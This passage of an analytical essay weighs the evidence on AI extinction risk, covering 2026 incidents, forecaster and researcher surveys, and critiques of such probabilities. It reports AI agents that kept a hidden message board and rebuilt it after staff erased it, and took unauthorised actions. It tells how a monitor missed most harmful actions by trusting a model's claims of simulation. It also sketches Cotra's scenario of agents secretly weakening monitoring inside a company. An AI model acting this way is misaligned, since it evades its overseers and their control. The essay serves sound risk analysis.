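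Suppose incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI goals are very hard to control, and a 45% chance if the problem is a fixable fault in current training. The Bayes factor is then 2, which raises Ord's estimate from one in five (odds of 1 to 4) to one in three (odds of 2 to 4). With an even chance of arrival, his total rises from 10% to about 17%.

Applying a factor of 2 for every incident would be a mistake. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. But these companies train their models in similar ways, so one shared fault could explain many of the incidents.

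A model that pursued the same unauthorised goal across unrelated tasks, and hid it from its developers, would be much stronger evidence of high risk, because such a model would be surprising if the risk were low. These investigations found no such model, which is only mildly reassuring because they would also have found none if a model had hidden its goal successfully.

### Failure to correct

Unintended goals lead to catastrophe only if people fail to notice them or can't stop the systems in time. The 2026 incidents are an early test of the superforecasters' expectation that people would contain the problem.

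People were slow to notice. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and staff erased the agents' message board when they rebuilt the affected service. The managers in charge did not know the board existed, and agents had set up a new one by 8 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

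Anthropic found one of its four incidents in August, seven months after it happened. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. When researchers ran one of the company's existing monitors on the worst incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's written claims that everything was simulated. When they removed those claims, it flagged about half.

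Once they understood what had happened, the companies took some expensive steps. OpenAI paused part of its training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It also began monitoring models' written reasoning in many more tests and training runs. Anthropic added monitors that block such actions as they happen and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

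Governments have mostly relied on companies to manage these risks, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice, however, lists loss of control among four risks that developers must assess, as Uuk and colleagues note, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself. The institute reported a separate incident in August, in which a Claude model that was allowed internet access took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

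Outside reviewers often depend on the company they are reviewing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

The slow detection is more likely if correction will eventually fail, and the expensive response is more likely if correction will succeed. It is unclear which is stronger evidence, so the combined Bayes factor is probably close to 1. The low risk ratings for present models don't change this, because both optimists and pessimists would expect them for systems that can't yet take over.

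The incidents count somewhat against Soares's fear that people may get hardly any warning before a system becomes unstoppable, because people have had at least one serious warning and the systems involved were still easy to shut down. Cotra thinks it may be the last clear warning, since these agents made little effort to hide from people and later ones might. She describes a scenario in which agents secretly keep running inside an AI company, recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring, while the company and then governments come to depend on them. At the end of August 2026, she expected agents to be capable of the first stage within about six months. That part of her forecast will soon be testable, but each later stage requires people to keep missing what is happening.

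### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument that people can stay in control of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations had to adapt before they could make full use of them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish between what a system can do and how much power people give it. An electricity company, for example, would not let an AI system that had failed at less important work run the grid. They expect limited permissions, monitoring and ordinary cybersecurity to provide much of the protection needed to keep AI safe, even if its goals are imperfect.

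The 2026 incidents support this view. Configuration mistakes and missing safeguards played a large part in them, as they do in many ordinary computer break-ins. Anthropic found that the filters in its released products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The companies responded with fairly ordinary remedies, such as better isolation and closer monitoring.

Fast adoption of chatbots is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, though some critics think AI is spreading too quickly for comparisons with older technologies to be reassuring. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that Americans had taken up AI faster than personal computers or the internet. But reported use in the United States ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, and asking a chatbot for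 help gives it very little power.

The Hugging Face attack started inside OpenAI, which is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. The agents were running a model that the company never intended to release. No hospital or electricity company had to trust them first, so slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection. Cotra's route to takeover also begins inside an AI developer. The risk therefore depends largely on whether developers, who compete to build better models quickly, will restrict their own agents as carefully as the two expect other organisations to.

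People on both sides contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Kapoor was in its writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, although the report does not necessarily represent any contributor's views. It states that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control, but that abilities that could undermine control have improved in tests. It also finds too little evidence to tell whether today's behaviour would lead to a loss of control in more capable systems. The report came out in February, before the Hugging Face attack. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cited the report and repeated that current capabilities were insufficient to cause a loss of control.

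### From loss of control to extinction

We learn little from any of these incidents about what AI systems would do to people after taking over. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that extinction needs its own explanation, separate from any argument for collapse or disempowerment. Because humans live in many different places and can adapt, that explanation has to cover why nobody could stop the disaster, shelter from it or recover afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step does not automatically support the next, and they give no overall probability.

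Public estimates of "doom" often don't distinguish between these outcomes. Some people use the word to mean extinction, and others use it to mean a collapse or a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt roughly guesses that if AI systems with goals their developers never intended seized nearly all power, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. In that scenario, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, on average.

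Most of the extinction risk in his estimate comes from industrial growth. An AI economy that expanded without regard for people might boil the oceans or break up the Earth for materials. Being spread across the planet helped humans survive eruptions and ice ages, but it wouldn't help if the whole planet became uninhabitable.

Keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such systems could eventually use, so Greenblatt thinks even a slight motive could be enough. He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85%, either because the systems care a little about humans or because someone else, perhaps an alien civilisation, would reward them for sparing us. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because competing systems could not agree to slow down. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68%, or about a 70% chance that people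 are spared for this reason. After adjusting for stronger motives and for systems that don't want rapid growth, he puts the risk of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%.

He adds 4% for systems that have killing people as a goal. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, he gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself does, because killing people might make it easier to seize or keep power. Together these come to about 23%, close to his rounded total of 25%.

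The assumption about motives matters most. One commenter put the chance that the systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Using that figure in Greenblatt's method, with his other assumptions unchanged, raises the chance of extinction to roughly one half. John Clark Levin objects to the middle of Greenblatt's range. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because humans would fight back instead of waiting for industrial growth to kill them.

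Multiplying Ord's 10% by Greenblatt's 25% gives a 2.5% risk of extinction from AI. That is 250 times Ord's figure for natural risk, and about 22 times the bound of 1 in 870 per century from the record of *Homo sapiens*. The next table shows how the result changes with other values.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Share that end in extinction | Extinction risk | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
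| 10% | 50% | 5% | 500 |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5% | 250 |
| 5% | 25% | 1.25% | 125 |
| 1% | 25% | 0.25% | 25 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 5 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1 |

The 2.5% is probably somewhat too high for a strict comparison, because Ord's 10% may include catastrophes in which no AI system takes over, and Greenblatt's 300 years could extend well beyond Ord's end date of 2120. But Ord's 1 in 10,000 for natural risk is also too high for extinction alone. Neither correction seems large enough to eliminate the 250-fold difference.

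### How far the findings move an estimate

Someone who starts with Ord's two factors gets a total of 10%. A sceptic who agrees with Ord about arrival but puts the chance of catastrophe afterwards at 1 in 500 gets 0.1%. Suppose both then raise the chance of arrival to 90%, double the odds of catastrophe after arrival because of the evidence of unintended goals, and make no change for the mixed record on correction. The first person's total rises to 30% and the sceptic's to about 0.36%.

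Each estimate has roughly tripled or quadrupled, but the first is still more than 80 times the second. There is now strong evidence that AI agents are capable, and weaker evidence that they can pursue their tasks in ways nobody intended. It would take much stronger evidence to bring the two people's estimates close together, because they disagree mostly about whether people could still correct more capable systems. Answers to that question are so far based mainly on argument, and Greenblatt's 25% is based entirely on it.

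## What forecasters and experts estimate, and how far to trust them

Several research groups have asked large numbers of people for the kind of probability that Ord and Carlsmith worked out themselves. In these surveys and tournaments, everyone in a group at least estimates the probability of the same event. Single figures from well-known people are less useful because they answered different questions at different times. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures ranging from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

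### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of whom specialised in AI. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well in writing. Among other things, they estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

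The 29 AI experts who answered gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, excluding disease, at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. Their estimate for AI was about 88 times as high. Including their separate estimate of 0.0018% for natural pathogens lowers the ratio to about 62.

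Hadshar's summary gives an estimate of natural extinction risk only for the superforecasters, 0.0043%. If the AI experts accepted that figure, their ratio of AI risk to natural risk would be about 700, not far below Ord's 1,000. The groups' ratios are calculated from medians, so a typical member's own ratio could be different. Even so, the superforecasters, the group best known for doubting AI extinction, rated it nearly 100 times as likely as natural extinction.

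The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and AI a 2.13% chance. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Hadshar writes that Ord agrees with them on such ratios, but Ord's table puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war.

### Surveys of AI researchers

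In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation, invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part. Each person received one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction.

In the broadest version of the question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. The version limited to the next 100 years had a mean of 14.4%.

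The remaining version of the question was about human inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. That is twice the median for the broadest version, although loss of control is only one way for AI advances to cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two versions, so they may each have been consistent, but the two medians are inconsistent with each other. The researchers' forecasts of AI progress were similarly inconsistent. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of being able to do every job by 2116.

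AI Impacts' *FAQ* says nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. If a quarter of these catastrophes ended in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses for AI takeovers, the 5% would imply a 1.25% chance of extinction, between the tournament's two medians. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, analysed 4,260 survey responses from June and July 2024. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for a probability. Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk, which seems at first to contradict the results above. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation, and another 4% were about alignment and control. O'Donovan and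 colleagues see these findings as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives in the media and policy.

The two surveys are compatible because a person's main worry need not be the worst outcome they think possible. A researcher might give AI a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem. Another might name extinction as their main worry while giving it a 1% chance. The 3.4% figure measures what researchers worry about most, so it can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

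### Later estimates

In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

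Audiences can be even more worried. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked attendees nearly the same question as AI Impacts, and the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the higher figure partly to who chose to attend and partly to AI progress since 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 under two scenarios. If progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median is 2%. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best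 humans at mental and physical tasks, the median is 10%, and the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%.

Combining the 2% and the 10% would require a probability for each scenario. In an earlier round, the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled the rapid scenario, and the average expert's answer was 23%. This isn't a probability of rapid progress, because an expert could expect 23% of colleagues to choose that scenario while being sure that they would be wrong. The institute first reported it as one, then changed the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

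In March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares this with Ord's broader estimate of 1 in 6 as if both were estimates of extinction. Researchers have also put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and the typical answer was 10% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Models learn from text people wrote, so this is hardly independent evidence.

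| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
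| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

Averaging these medians would not give the probability of any particular event. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100, without assuming any particular rate of progress. That is higher than both LEAP figures, but the two groups contain different experts, so we can't tell from these figures whether opinion has shifted over time.

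### Who takes part and how they are asked

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints that the AI Impacts survey is biased towards alarm. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and in which concern about AI is common. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the median risk estimate would be too high.

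AI Impacts has a good answer to the charge that its 5% median came from worried people being more likely to respond. Its invitation did not mention risk, and it paid people to take part. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and alarm is unlikely to be why they responded. Some bias could remain, because only about 15% of those invited took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started their survey, and only about 4% of the people they invited gave usable responses.

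Selection is a bigger problem for the tournament's experts. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and roughly half of the experts dropped out. We therefore can't infer much about AI researchers in general from the AI experts' 3% estimate. Selection was deliberate at the Summit on Existential Security, and people who considered the risk negligible would have had little reason to go.

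The wording of a question can matter even more. In one experiment, the institute gave some members of the public examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in percentages, a difference larger than the gap between natural risk and AI risk.

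AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own result. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Both points are reasonable, but a direct test on AI researchers would be better evidence.

### Why the groups disagree

Four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, hardly changed the views of either side in the tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views because a forecast for 2100 was unlikely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Extreme long-run forecasts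 alone prove little, because anyone who thinks the danger begins with much more capable systems would make them too.

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eleven "concerned" experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism, and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The groups read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The final medians still differed by a factor of about 200 in odds.

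The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. A future in which billions of people lived under AI control would not count. Ord's definition is wider, so these participants may have seen more risk of existential catastrophe in his sense than the study reported.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project, so ignorance doesn't explain their disagreement. It may explain some disagreement in the wider field, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled AI researchers know little about the main ideas in AI safety.

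The groups also gave similar odds that powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. Dividing each group's risk by its chance of arrival, as in Ord's two-factor calculation, gives the risk if such AI arrives, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. The groups therefore disagree almost entirely about what happens after powerful AI exists.

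The sceptics expected that process to be much slower. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. They were also more confident that society would respond well, and thought killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI.

These expectations followed from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes any rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, one of the reference classes that Freitas-Groff used. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Each side could therefore place the burden of proof on the other, with the sceptics keeping the risk near zero unless danger was proven and the concerned group keeping it high unless safety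 was.

The groups' estimates were much closer over longer periods. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Estimates for extinction alone followed a similar pattern in a survey after the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI had arrived by 2070, and experts gave 6%. For extinction by 2200, they gave 3% and 7%, which narrowed the gap from sixfold to little more than twofold.

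Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The incidents of 2026 were demonstrations of a kind, but these forecasts were made three years earlier.

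### What the accuracy record shows

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but that individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Participants' accuracy was not clearly related to their estimates of existential risk.

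Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened on three tests of AI ability and to the date of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. Multiplying the ratios of their probabilities for the four results gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. That greatly overstates the evidence, because one mistake, expecting AI to improve slowly, could explain all four misses.

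Better forecasts of AI progress are also weak evidence about extinction. Both groups in the follow-up study already expected powerful AI by 2100, so faster progress mostly affects a point they agreed on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The respondents' median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly right, but they may understand AI progress well and still be wrong about its consequences.

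For questions about 2050 and 2100, the tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. The fifth of superforecasters who did best at this put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. Both figures are well below their groups' medians. But the experts' figure comes from only five people, and Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. They may just have known their own community better.

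### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any of these numbers. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by pointing to a record of good judgement. They find all three lacking for human extinction caused by AI.

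Induction fails, in their view, because nothing in the past is similar enough. Deduction requires a reliable model, which exists for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how rare large impacts are from thousands of small ones, and physicists can estimate how big an impact would have to be to destroy agriculture worldwide. No comparable model describes how technology and governments will develop.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, which varies widely, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the published graph. In their written reasons, participants speculated about what AI might do but gave no quantitative models of how it would cause extinction.

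They argue that a good record on other questions would not help, because scoring can't detect inflated small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, but answers 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. F is better, but G is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point.

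They then estimate how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of the better score. Let ε be G's minimum, here 0.01. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, their average scores differ by about ε². Luck produces a difference of roughly 1/√N after N forecasts. For the real difference to exceed the one due to luck, N has to be around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common rule, the average difference is only about ε³, and N has to be around a trillion.

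These numbers depend on the choice of questions. If F and G answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 forecasts. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer forecasts to detect. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and those estimates are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens.

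So scoring can detect inflated small probabilities if there are enough suitable questions. In practice, it is hard to find hundreds of independent rare events that have known outcomes and are similar enough to AI extinction for forecasting skill to carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no forecaster has a track record on such a set of events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of the range. But they acknowledge in a note that the rule rewards reporting the average of the range, which is also the right number to act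 on, as in the example of the four possible worlds. Self-selection is the more serious concern, though superforecasters still give much lower estimates than AI experts.

### Whether anyone can do without an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think these restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked why policies should have to work well if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

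AI Impacts makes a more general reply, that every policy is a bet on some guess about the future. Suppose a safety rule would cost as much as the loss of 80,000 lives and would cut the chance of AI extinction by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, the rule breaks even when that chance is 1 in 10,000:

0.1 × 1/10,000 × 8 billion = 80,000

A government that rejects the rule because the danger is too small is treating extinction from AI as less likely than 1 in 10,000, even if it never states a number. It could have other reasons for rejecting the rule, such as thinking it wouldn't work. But ignoring the risk because nobody can measure it has the same effect as estimating it at close to zero.

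Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. This argument doesn't depend on how large the risk is. It is a good reason to demand a public explanation before a government restricts AI, and a survey median is a poor explanation. However, allowing AI development also exposes people to whatever risk it carries, including people who reasonably doubt that it is safe, so a government that allows it owes them an explanation too.
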